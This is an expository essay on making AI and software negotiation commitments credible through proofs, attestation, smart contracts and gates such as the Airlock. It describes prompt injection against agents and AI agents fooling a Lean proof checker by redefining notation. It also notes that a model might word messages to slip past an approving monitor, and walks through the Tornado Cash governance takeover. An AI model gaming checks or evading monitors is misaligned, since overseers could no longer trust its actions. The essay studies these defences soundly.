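Physical attacks require access to the machine, so B can ask where it is. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed TEE.fail, some projects began to check that a machine was in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only specific processors they knew were in safe places.

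An ordinary Intel report doesn't show who controls the machine. According to the post on physical integrity, anyone can download Google's firmware, run it on a machine in a basement, and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud. Intel has published a format in which a data-centre operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, but the tools for using it weren't available when the post appeared. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm which provider has the hardware. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already sign their reports, although Amazon's system, Nitro, doesn't encrypt memory and so offers no protection from Amazon's own staff.

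With such a statement, B has to trust the operator as well as the manufacturer. The statement doesn't help B if A is the operator or can bribe one of the operator's technicians.

A could spread the risk by running the same program with several operators and requiring every copy to sign a deal before it counts. With five copies, A's owner would have to corrupt all five to accept 50, but a single broken copy would also stop A from accepting an offer of 70. The arrangement makes a refusal more reliable and a promise to pay less reliable.

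### Can anything else act for A?

Even a genuine report from a secure data centre shows only that the proved program is running. A's owner may have a second machine with a program that accepts 50, or may phone B and agree to an even split. Isolation like seL4's doesn't help, because it applies only within one machine.

If B knew exactly how much computing power A had, it could try to leave A no capacity to run anything besides the proved program by setting it puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. But A would have to leave itself defenceless during the talks, and it could hide some of its hardware or find a faster way to solve the puzzles. The idea fails anyway for a commitment to refuse, because accepting 50 takes almost no computing power.

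B also cannot solve the problem by promising to deal only with the proved program. If A's owner phoned and accepted 50, B would gladly take the deal, and both of them know it.

It is easier to control what a deal needs to take effect. Suppose the 100 is in an account that pays out only on a signature from the key that the proved program generated. A's owner can run other programs, but none of them can release the money, so B doesn't have to look for them. B only has to check the rules of the account, and in particular that no other key can release the money.

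A's owner could still undercut the program with a private payment. B could ask the owner for 20 in advance and promise to offer 70 in return. Once B has the 20, it has an incentive to keep its promise because making the offer earns it another 30. The owner ends up with 70 − 20 = 50, which is better than no deal, even though the program never accepts less than 70. To be firmly bound, the owner must also be unable to pay B, or B must be unable to reach the owner.

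### Can A replace the program later?

An attestation report describes the software that a machine loaded when it started. It doesn't stop A's owner from later switching the machine off and starting another program. If the key that releases the 100 existed only in the first program's memory, switching the machine off destroys the key, and nobody can collect the money. A commitment to refuse would still hold, but a promise to pay B would be broken.

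If the program saves its state to a disk, the owner may be able to restart it from an older copy. That would undo a commitment to walk away after three low offers, because the owner could restore a copy in which the count was still zero. It wouldn't affect a rule that applies regardless of what happened earlier, such as A's refusal of anything below 70.

The owner also controls what reaches the program and what leaves it. Grigor and colleagues designed a system that attaches evidence to each of an agent's outputs, so that others can verify that the declared agent produced that output. They note that this doesn't make the agent fully independent of its host, which can still delay messages, withhold them or show only the ones it likes. A host can also feed false data to an honest program, and the program's attestation would look the same.

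### Running the program in public

A blockchain avoids many of these problems because the program doesn't run on A's machine. On Ethereum, thousands of computers store every smart contract's code, run it on the same inputs and check one another's results. A could publish a contract that holds the 100 and pays both sides when B submits an offer that leaves A at least 70. If the offer is lower, the money stays in the contract.

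B can download the code at the contract's address and compare it byte for byte with the code that A proved. B can also run an Ethereum node and recompute the results itself, so it doesn't need a signature from a chip manufacturer. No other program can release the money, and A can't switch the contract off.

B still has to trust that the participants who control most of the network won't collude, and that the community won't step in, as it did after the attack on the DAO in 2016. Most of Ethereum's users adopted a software change that moved the stolen money to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw it. A dispute over one bargain is unlikely to provoke a similar response.

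Public execution also has drawbacks. Every step requires a fee, and a contract can't hold secret data because anyone can read its memory. These limits hardly affect the six-line program, but they rule out running a large negotiating agent this way.

The contract must also be able to hold the 100. If A and B are dividing the future profits of a joint venture, there is nothing to lock up yet. A could lock up a deposit that it forfeits if it ever settles for less than 70, much like the bet Schelling's house buyer makes. Somebody would have to report the settlement to the contract, and B normally has no reason to report a deal it likes, but it does if it receives the forfeited deposit. With a deposit of more than 50, A's owner would then lose money by accepting an even split.

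### The Tornado Cash takeover

Ethereum's rule that nobody can change a contract's code once had an exception. In May 2023, an attacker used it to take over the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments on Ethereum come from. Holders of Tornado Cash's token vote on changes to the service. Each proposal is a contract, and if the vote succeeds, the governance contract runs the proposal's code with its own authority.

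The attacker submitted a proposal and said it worked like an earlier one that had passed, but the new proposal contained an extra function that let it delete itself. After the voters approved it, the attacker deleted the proposal's contract and put different code at the same address, and the governance contract ran the new code. This gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones.

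The trick depended on how Ethereum assigns addresses. Ethereum normally computes a new contract's address from its creator's address and the number of contracts that creator has already made, without using the new contract's code. The attacker made the proposal contract with a small "factory" contract, which had been created by a second method that allows a deleted contract to be recreated at its old address. The attacker deleted both contracts and then recreated the factory. This reset the factory's count, so the next contract it made got the address that the voters had approved, but the attacker could choose new code for it.

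Later that month the attacker proposed handing control back, and the proposal passed. In March 2024 Ethereum changed the delete instruction so that a contract can remove its own code only in the transaction that creates it, which prevents this kind of replacement between a vote and its execution.

A proof about the original proposal would have remained valid even after that code was gone, because it would have covered only that code. B should therefore compare the code when it makes its offer, even if it has done so before. It should also ask for a proof that the contract can't delete itself or, like the proxies described earlier, pass control to code that somebody can change.

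### Updates that must come with a proof

Thomas Dickerson and colleagues proposed proof-carrying smart contracts in 2018 to allow updates while preventing this sort of substitution. A contract's code can change but its specification can't, as with the trusted deployer that Antonino and colleagues later designed. Anyone who submits new code has to include a proof that it meets the specification. The computers that maintain the blockchain check the proof and reject the update if the check fails.

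This makes proof checking part of the blockchain's rules, so B doesn't have to trust a separate deployer. If Tornado Cash's governance had run under a specification that nobody gets votes without depositing tokens, the blockchain would have rejected the attacker's replacement code, because it violated that specification and so could not have a valid proof.

This protection would take a lot of computation, because every computer that maintains the blockchain would have to check every proof. They would all depend on the same rules for checking, so one soundness bug could expose every contract to replacement at once. The specification is also permanent, so B could never close a loophole in it.

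### A neutral host

The simplest arrangement is for a host that both sides trust to run A's program and hold the 100. B checks A's proof, and the host confirms which code it has loaded. This restores the main advantage of classical proof-carrying code, since the program's author no longer runs it. Tennenholtz's shared computer was such a host.

B can't be the host itself. It could read A's key out of the program's memory and sign a deal that gives A nothing.

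For agreements between states, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. Harack thinks that confidential computing, which includes TDX and SEV-SNP, is probably good enough for commercial AI systems, but doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Two companies could use a simpler arrangement, such as having a bank or law firm run the program on a computer in its own office.

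For a commitment as simple as A's, the host may not need a program. An escrow agent, who holds money until certain conditions are met, could follow a written instruction to return any offer below 70. The proof becomes useful when the program is too long for the host to understand. The host then has to vouch only for which program it is running, not for what the program does.

The host also has to resist pressure from both sides. If B offers 50 and the program rejects it, A and B would both want the host to override the program, and together they could pay it almost 100. The third party in Schelling's bet faced the same temptation. A host that expects to earn a fee of 1 on each of a thousand future deals would lose more by overriding the program than A and B can offer, but only if its other customers would find out.

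## Can proofs bind an agent too complex to verify?

So far, the commitment program has been short enough to verify. But A may want a large language model to negotiate, because B will argue, propose unusual terms and ask questions that six lines of code can't answer. If A instructs the model to reject any offer below 70, can A prove that it will?

A can prove very little that would help. The software that runs a language model is fairly simple: it combines the text so far with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to choose each next word. A could prove that the software does this arithmetic correctly, but B would learn nothing from that about how A's model handles offers. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, and training adjusts them without producing any line of code that compares an offer with 70, so A has nothing on which to build an invariant. The commitment property also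 covers every history, which here means every text that anyone could send the model. It is probably false, because language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads diverts it from its instructions, and a single message that gets A's model to accept 50 would refute the property.

An agent that can pick up new tools is even harder to verify. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) show in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* that if tools can contain arbitrary programs, no method can decide in advance, for every tool, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. The reason is much the same as in Rice's theorem.

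### Guarding the key instead

A can leave the language model unproved and instead restrict what it can do. Suppose again that no deal takes effect without a signature from A's key. The model talks to B, but a separate program, the gate, holds the key and inspects every deal before signing it. The model can tell B that it accepts 50, but the deal won't take effect because the gate won't sign it.

David and colleagues studied gates of this kind for AI agents that attack a client's computers to find security flaws and must not attack anyone else's. In their main example, the agent may send at most 10,000 web requests, all to the client's own addresses and of types that only read data. Before each action, the gate checks the target, the type of action, the remaining budget and the destination of any data labelled as sensitive. David and colleagues proved that the actions the gate admits always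 comply with the rules, whatever the agent attempts, as long as every action passes through the gate with a correct description. The argument is short because the gate admits an action only after checking it against the rules and everything it has already admitted. Lean has checked the core of the proof.

A gate like this is enough for A's commitment. It compares the offer with 70 and needs no proof from the language model. But a gate can decide only questions that somebody has written a procedure for. Suppose B offers a small program that will compute A's payment from next year's sales. No general procedure can determine whether such a program always pays at least 70. The gate could reject all such offers, and A would lose some good deals. Or it could sign whenever somebody proves that the payment never falls below 70.

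### What each request must prove

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a proof-checking gate called the Airlock. The agent runs inside it and can act on the outside world only through a fixed list of tools. For each tool call, the agent must send a proof that the action keeps the contract, and the Airlock runs the tool only if the proof passes. The agent, which nobody has to trust, does the hard work of finding the proof.

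The contract describes the situation at any moment as a state, which includes whatever matters to the parties, such as the money committed so far. Three parts of the contract determine what the agent has to prove:

- The constraint, C, is a condition that every state must satisfy while the contract is in force.
- Each tool has a model, D. Write D(i, s, s′) if using the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′. The model includes states partway through the action, and changes that other people might cause in the meantime.
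- The view is the part of the state that the agent can see.

From these the Airlock computes the obligation, the statement that the agent must prove. If the agent sees v and asks to use a tool with input i, the obligation is:

*For every state s that satisfies C and would look like v to the agent, D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and every such s′ satisfies C.*

The agent has to consider every state that would look the same to it, because it can't tell which is real. It also has to consider every outcome the model allows, however unlikely.

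Requiring at least one outcome prevents a request from passing just because the model allows none, which would make "every outcome satisfies C" automatically true. Contract writers can also use this requirement to impose conditions. For example, the model of a tool that pays the agent's fee might allow no outcomes until the job is done, so the agent has to prove that the job is done before it can collect.

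The state may change while the agent searches for a proof, because the Airlock keeps repeating a control step that checks for the deadline and can close the contract. The agent chooses how many control steps its request can wait, and its proof must cover every state those steps could produce. The request expires once the Airlock has taken more steps than that.

### Two hotel bookings

In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, and the agency would like to steer them to hotels that pay it a commission. The constraint has three clauses:

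- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

An AI model supplies the ratings. The parties choose it and its prompt when they sign the contract.

The agent first tries to book a €260 room for the first night at Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The booking tool's model allows an outcome in which Belvedere is booked. Belvedere has no recorded rating, so that outcome violates the third clause. The obligation is therefore false, and a sound checker will accept no proof of it. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher one, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5.

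Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent asks to book it for the first night at €900. Nothing has been spent yet, so whether the booking succeeds, fails or is still in progress, the total committed is at most €900, and the hotel's rating is 8. The agent can't see the passport's contents, so it has to consider states in which they differ, but they don't affect any clause. The obligation is true, the agent proves it, and the Airlock makes the booking.

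The Airlock doesn't need to recognise the agency's conflict of interest. It also blocks a prompt injection without detecting it. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address and the agent tries to comply, the Airlock stops it because the agent can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate.

A gate with fixed rules could enforce the same €2,000 budget by capping each night at €600. But as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, it would reject a €900 night followed by two €500 nights, which total only €1,900. They proved that their obligation is the least restrictive safe test, given the tool models and what the agent can see. Any other safe gate using the same information admits only requests whose obligation is true, and it may reject some of those.

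### Why the Airlock writes the statement

The agent sends a proof but not the statement to be proved. If it could choose the statement, it could prove something trivial instead. Necula and Lee's operating system computed the verification condition itself for the same reason.

Letting the agent choose the notation would be nearly as dangerous. Lean lets users define abbreviations, and one could turn the whole obligation into "True", which is trivial to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents used such changes of notation to fool a system that accepted Lean proofs. The Airlock can avoid this by building the obligation directly in the language of the proof kernel, where abbreviations have no effect.

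The Airlock must also run exactly the request it checked, and use each proof only once. Otherwise the agent could prove that a €900 booking is safe when nothing has been spent, then use the same proof for three such bookings, committing €2,700. After each action, the agent has to start again from a new view.

### Putting A's key in the Airlock

For A's commitment, the state would contain a list of the deals signed so far, and the constraint would require every deal on it to leave A at least 70. The language model gets a tool called sign. For a requested call that would sign a deal leaving A with x, the tool's model allows two outcomes: the list stays the same, or x is added to it. If the list already satisfied the constraint, both outcomes satisfy it exactly when x ≥ 70, so the proof obligation reduces to that inequality, which takes one line to prove for an offer of 70 and is false for an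 offer of 50.

B has to read the constraint and the tool's model, and it needs evidence that the Airlock is running and holds the only copy of the key. B doesn't need to know anything about A's language model, because the guarantee doesn't depend on who makes the requests. It would still hold if A replaced the language model halfway through the talks or had its owner type the messages.

The proof can also come from anyone. If B offers a payment that depends on next year's sales, B may be in the best position to prove that the payment never falls below 70, since B wrote the formula and wants the deal. A's agent can pass B's proof on to the Airlock.

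The guarantee lasts only until the contract ends, so A has to be careful about how it ends. In the travel example, the Airlock holds €300 for the agency's fee and refunds it to the family if the deadline passes. If the Airlock returned A's key to its owner in the same way, B could wait for the deadline and then agree on an even split with the owner, so the Airlock should destroy the key instead. The contract also shouldn't let A and B cancel it by mutual consent, because both would want to cancel after an offer of 50 was rejected.

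The Airlock is less helpful with promises to pay, because it guarantees only safety properties and so can't ensure that a payment eventually goes through. But meeting a deadline is also a safety property, so if the contract has a deadline, the Airlock must start closing the contract by then. A could therefore hand over 20 in advance and make paying B part of every way of closing the contract. B would know that the payment will start on time, though a bank might still fail to complete it.

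### What the Airlock can't control

The Airlock controls the key but not A's owner. As before, B could ask the owner for 20 in advance from another account and then offer 70. The deal at 70 would look ordinary, so the Airlock would sign it.

The language model could itself arrange such a side deal with B while they chat. David and colleagues exclude the contents of permitted messages from their guarantee, since their gate checks a message's destination but not its meaning. An Airlock contract could require a second AI model to approve each message, but the negotiating model might find wording that gets past it.

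B can't always deal with outside actions by describing them in the contract. Suppose A's owner has kept a copy of the key and could sign a deal at 50 at any time. If the Airlock's list doesn't change when the owner signs, the list no longer matches reality. If the list does change, the tool models have to allow for it. But then every request, even a harmless one, has a possible outcome that breaks the constraint, so the agent can't prove any obligation and the Airlock can't sign anything. The only useful solution is to make sure the owner has no copy.

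### What the guarantee depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues proved by induction that the constraint holds at every instant from the contract's start until its close, for every agent and every sequence of requests and attempted proofs. The control step puts the contract into force only in a state that satisfies the constraint. If the constraint holds when an action starts, the accepted proof guarantees that it holds during the action and afterwards, so it also holds when the next action starts.

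The theorem and the further step from the Airlock's records to the real world both require several assumptions. The table applies these assumptions to A's key.

| Assumption | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | The Airlock accepts a false proof and signs a deal at 50 |
| The Airlock follows its published procedure | It checks a proof about 70 and then signs 50 |
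| The control step keeps the constraint | The Airlock signs a deal at 50 while closing the contract |
| The tool models include everything the tools can do | A request to sign one deal also signs an old draft at 50 |
| The records match the world | The owner signs 50 with a copy of the key, and the list doesn't show it |
| The constraint captures what the parties want | A deal gives A 70 but obliges A to pay back 20 |
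| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The language model reads the key and signs a deal itself |

Only the last assumption concerns the agent, specifically what it can access, not how it thinks. If the agent can't interfere with a running tool, anything that happens during the run could also have happened with the agent switched off. Engineers can therefore verify or test the tools once, without any agent present, and rely on the results for every agent.

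Making the records match the world takes careful design. For the travel budget, the Airlock writes a virtual card's spending limit in a ledger before it asks a payment provider to issue the card. If it waited for a receipt before making the entry, a merchant could charge a card that the ledger didn't yet include. Each card's charges are at most its limit, and its limit is at most the amount recorded for it in the ledger, so the total charged is at most the ledger's total, which the constraint keeps at or below €2,000. The family still depends on the payment provider to refuse charges above the limit, and no proof about the Airlock can guarantee that.

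The family and the agency use remote attestation to check which version of the Airlock is running. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host it, because the parties check the software rather than the host. That seems too optimistic for B, because a machine's owner can forge an attestation report cheaply. B should insist on a host that A doesn't control.

The evidence for the scheme is mostly mathematical. The researchers have published an implementation and a Lean formalisation of their definitions and theorems, but they haven't evaluated the scheme in practice. It isn't known whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, whether agents can find the proofs before their requests expire, or whether the scheme costs less than other safeguards. The researchers suggest that evaluations should count completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that rejected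 every request would prevent violations but complete no tasks. They also warn that credible commitments can make threats more effective.

The theorems cover only one acting agent, and a planned follow-up paper is meant to cover several agents that share resources. The restriction to one agent matters little for A's refusal, because B's agent can count as part of the outside world. It would matter if A and B both wanted to bind their agents under a single contract.

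### Other checks on actions and outputs

Rashie and Rashi (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposed a similar gate for AI agents that trade or lend money. An AI system called Aristotle translates a firm's written policies into Lean, which then checks each transaction against them before it goes ahead. Rashie and Rashi acknowledge that the translation is the weak point. If an attacker gets Aristotle to map a forbidden action to a permitted term, the action will pass the check and go ahead.

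The paper gives a time of about five microseconds per check, but it has no measurements of its own. The figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules, and is the time a Lean program takes to evaluate a request. Checking a proof is a different task and could take much longer.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that attaches a proof to each answer instead of each action. The user checks that the answer follows from signed inputs under a published rule, then records a cryptographic commitment to the answer and the proof in a permanent log before acting on the answer. An auditor can later ask to see the proof. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. They leave open whether the inputs are genuine and whether the rule is right.

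Such a log is useful when somebody will later want to complain, as a tax office might about a return with no valid proof. But B would not complain if A accepted 50 outside the log.

### A commitment that assumes an honest oracle

The other schemes restrict what an agent can do. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, a 2026 paper by Ondras from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies agents that would like to cooperate but can't be sure of each other. It uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose sharing a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing. Both do best if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal can expect an average of 2 from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare.

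In Ondras's scheme, the agents play through a wrapper, software that records whether each agent says it will cooperate and makes that statement binding. For example, suppose the wrapper sends both hunters after the stag if both have promised to cooperate, and after hares otherwise. A hunter who promises gets 4 if the other also promises and 3 if not, while a hunter who refuses always gets 3, so promising is never worse and sometimes better. Ondras proved this in Lean for every two-player game with the Stag Hunt's ordering of payoffs, and for versions with more players. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, since neither hunter gains by switching alone, but mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone.

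The agents can be as opaque as language models, since nobody has to read their code or weights. But the theorem assumes a trusted oracle that reports the agents' commitments truthfully. Ondras wrote this assumption into the Lean code as an explicit condition, with examples of an oracle that meets it and one that doesn't. Hardware attestation, which might supply a real oracle, appears only as a design sketch. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which appears to describe the same Lean code, describes the assumption as an external attestation that faithfully reflects a player's intent. The build also fails if any of 56 definitions and theorems comes to depend on an axiom outside Lean's standard set, so nobody can add another assumption that way unnoticed.

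In the Stag Hunt, both players gain if the other's commitment is real, so neither has much reason to fake one. Unlike those players, A has a reason to fake its commitment. If B assumed an honest oracle, it would be taking for granted what A might be lying about.

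## How do checkable proofs change a negotiation?

Even a valid proof leaves B with some doubt, because the proof checker may have a bug, A may have forged the hardware report, or B may have missed a loophole in the statement. If B gets a sure 30 by conceding and at most 50 by calling the bluff, it should still concede once it gives the commitment at least a 0.4 probability of being real.

### How good must the check be?

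Suppose that 1,000 parties make A's claim and 100 of them are really bound, so B starts with a credence of 0.1. All 100 bound parties pass B's check, and so do 45 (5%) of the 900 feigners. Of the 145 that pass, 100 are bound, so a pass raises B's credence to about 0.69 and B should concede. The table gives the result for other checks.

| Feigners who pass | B's credence after a pass | What B should offer A |
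|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 70 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 70 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.69 | 70 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.40 | 70 or 50 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.18 | 50 |
| All | 0.10 | 50 |

The check is good enough if at most one feigner in six passes. If B starts with a credence of p that the commitment is genuine, the largest acceptable share of feigners who pass is 1.5p/(1 − p). A B that starts at 0.01 therefore needs a check that at most one feigner in 66 can pass. These limits apply to the whole chain of evidence, so a flawless proof checker is of little use if half of all feigners can fake the evidence about which program is running.

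The calculation assumes that every genuine committer passes. If only half can produce a proof in time, the check can let through at most one feigner in 12. The calculation also assumes that a feigner would accept 50 but nothing lower. If B knew that a feigner would settle for 20, calling the bluff could earn B 80. B should then concede only if its credence that the commitment is genuine is at least 0.625, and the check can let through at most one feigner in 15, even if every genuine committer passes.

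The 5% is also less stable than the error rate of a medical test, because it depends on how many unbound parties know of a flaw. If one of them sells its discovery to the rest, the share that pass could jump from 5% to 100%, and a pass would then leave B's credence at 0.1. B may also misjudge how good its check is. Feigners who find a flaw can exploit it every time, and the others may not bother to send a proof, so B might never see a bad proof rejected and might wrongly conclude that its check is excellent.

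Some checks are too weak to detect a feigned commitment. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other. Many of them cooperated if the opponent's code contained text that meant "I will cooperate with you", which any defector could include. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, stable pairs of programs lead only to outcomes that were already stable without the programs.

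A weak check also means that fewer parties bind themselves. Suppose A can either bind itself or try a fake that has a 5% chance of passing, and B offers an even split to anyone without a proof that passes. Let q be the probability that B concedes when it receives a proof that passes. Binding itself earns A 70q on average, and faking earns 50 + q, so A should bind itself only if q is above about 0.72. If every fake passed, faking would earn 50 + 20q, which is always at least 70q. A would then have no reason to bind itself, so B would have no reason to believe a claim to be bound.

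### When no proof arrives

If A could easily prove a real commitment, B can take the lack of a proof as a sign that A isn't bound. Economists call the more general version of this argument unraveling. Suppose sellers can prove how good their products are. The best sellers do so, and buyers then expect less from those who stay silent. The best of the remaining sellers now have a reason to supply proof too, and so on until only the worst are silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton list several reasons this can fail. For example, proof may take too much money or effort to supply, or the other side may not know whether a party can supply it.

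If a proof costs $500 and the parties are dividing $100, nobody will send one, so B can infer nothing from its absence. At lower prices, cost is a weak explanation for silence from an A that has already bound itself. Such an A gets nothing unless B believes it, so it should be willing to pay up to $70 for a proof. But it may have run out of time. Suppose B's initial credence that A is committed is 0.6, half of genuine committers can't produce a proof before the deadline, and no feigner can pass the check. Of 1,000 parties, 300 genuine committers and 400 feigners then send nothing. B's credence that a silent party is committed is therefore 300/700, or about 0.43, so B should concede even without a proof.

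Another innocent reason for A's silence is that its code might contain secrets, such as its customers' names or the prices it pays suppliers. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, and could prove it by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't risk a surprise attack without knowing the weak point, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it knew, it would attack. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection, and if country 1 thinks strength unlikely enough, it makes an offer too low for country 2 to accept, and they fight.

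### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2 would use a device that reveals country 2's secrets only if country 1's device is bound to offer an acceptable split and not to exploit the weak point. If country 1 uses any other device, country 2 reveals nothing and takes whatever action hurts country 1 most.

Devices that let players disclose private information conditionally can provably sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much, on average, as it could get if the others kept their information secret and tried to hold its payoff down. These include all such outcomes that are efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Without conditional disclosure, some of these outcomes would fail because players would gain by lying about their private information.

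In the simplest version, each device recognizes only one exact partner, like Tennenholtz's equality test. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that simulate each other and disclose if the simulated partner does. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Shared random numbers ensure that all the programs do this together. A cheat can exploit this, but its average gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

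A program that discloses its source code may reveal its secrets before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the environment deletes its contents. A and B would still need assurance that the environment works as described.

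### Proofs about hidden rules

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, showed how a seller or auctioneer can use such proofs to commit to rules that nobody else ever sees, without entrusting them to a third party. They retell a story about the poet Goethe, who set a secret minimum price for a work and left it with his lawyer while a publisher made an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that and no more.

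To hide a price, the seller writes it in binary and commits to each digit separately. Both sides know two random numbers, g and h. For each digit, the seller picks a secret exponent r and publishes gʳ if the digit is 0 or hʳ if it is 1, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. The buyer can't tell which number the seller used, because either one raised to some exponent would give the same result. To change a digit later, the seller would need two exponents r and t with gʳ = hᵗ. Finding them would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty also protects much of the internet's traffic. A large quantum computer could solve it, and Canetti and colleagues note that the scheme would then need a different hard problem.

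A could lock in its minimum of 70 this way. In binary, 70 is 1000110. If B offers 50, A must show that its minimum is at least 51, which is 0110011. A can do this by showing that, for each 1 in 0110011, the hidden minimum has a 1 either in the same place or in some place further left where 0110011 has a 0. The leading 1 of 1000110 meets this condition for all four 1s. For each of the four, A proves that it knows the right exponent for at least one of the candidate digits, without revealing which. B learns only that the minimum is above 50.

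The general method works for any rules that can be written in bits. A could lock its whole program and prove that the program satisfies the commitment property B wrote. B would see evidence that A has both the program and a formal proof, without seeing either one. The guarantee depends on standard assumptions about which problems are hard and allows a tiny probability of error. Canetti and colleagues proved that the honest parties' work grows only slightly faster than if the rules were public. They estimate that their simple pricing examples could run on a smartwatch.

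With this method available, A can no longer use secrecy as an excuse for not sending a proof. But B can't look through a hidden program for problems that the formal statement missed. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help someone judge whether rules respect the spirit of a law, which no formula captures.

The scheme also has a seller prove that each outcome follows from the hidden rules, so that others can detect and punish a violation. B would be glad if A accepted 50, so A still needs something like an account that releases the 100 only when it receives a valid proof of the outcome.

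### Programs that look for proofs about each other

So far only A has offered proofs, but two programs can also base their decisions on proofs about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues' unexploitable agent follows the same rule.

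When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact they both cooperate. Let P be the statement that the first program cooperates and Q the statement that the second does. Their code guarantees that:

- if P has a proof, Q is true, because the second program will find the proof;
- if Q has a proof, P is true, for the same reason.

A proof of "P and Q" gives a proof of each half, so if "P and Q" has a proof, it is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a logic of this kind can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. Therefore "P and Q" has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

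The theorem seems to produce a proof from nothing, but it relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians know how to construct such sentences. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The logic can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
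3. Both programs find that proof, so they do cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 have shown that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is L itself, so L now has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The result depends on which proof each program searches for. Critch and colleagues considered a seemingly friendlier program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program defect against each other.

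*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that, at least for one particular proof system, the friendlier program cooperates and the program like FairBot defects when the two meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and each proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. No opponent can exploit the FairBot-like program, so it must be the one that defects.

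Barasz and colleagues mostly worked with programs that can search through proofs of any length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version of their result for programs that give up after considering every proof of up to k characters. Two FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether they would, and all of them got it wrong at first. Unlike Tennenholtz's test, the proof-based method also works for two programs written in different languages.

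The programs would take far too long to find a proof if they tried every string in turn. But Critch and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the right proof came first, both programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. The parties could therefore send the proof with their code, as in proof-carrying code, and each program would only have to check it. Somebody would still have to adapt the proof to the details of the two programs.

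A lemma by James Payor gives another way to reach cooperation, and *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it in terms of a group. The group is trustworthy if it would cooperate whenever it had a proof that it will cooperate. Suppose the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. A proof that it will cooperate is easily turned into a proof that it is trustworthy, so if the group had the first proof, it would cooperate. This means the group is trustworthy, and because it can prove this, it cooperates. The argument doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself.

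*Comparing Payor and Löb* warns that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on small differences in the strength of the logics the two sides use. FairBot tolerates some differences, but other designs are more sensitive. For example, Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot, which also defects against opponents that cooperate with everyone, can cooperate with a copy of itself only if it uses a stronger logic for one of its two checks than for the other.

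Checkable proofs don't settle how A and B should divide 100. Barasz and colleagues say that programs like theirs can turn other games into bargaining problems, but the researchers offer no guidance on how to solve those problems. If A's program agrees only when it can prove that it will get 70, and B's only when it can prove that it will get 50, neither proof exists and they make no deal.

### Refusing to look, or committing first

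B might do better to ignore A's proof. If A knows in advance that B won't look, A has no reason to bind itself, and B can expect 50 instead of 30. But if A is already bound, B's refusal to look may leave both with nothing. Once a proof exists, B will be tempted to look, because reading it could keep B from making an offer that A's program will reject.

To make its refusal believable, B could hand the talks to a simple program that reads no attachments and always offers an even split. The refusal is also a commitment, and it works only if A learns of it before binding itself. A may also want proof that nobody can override the program.

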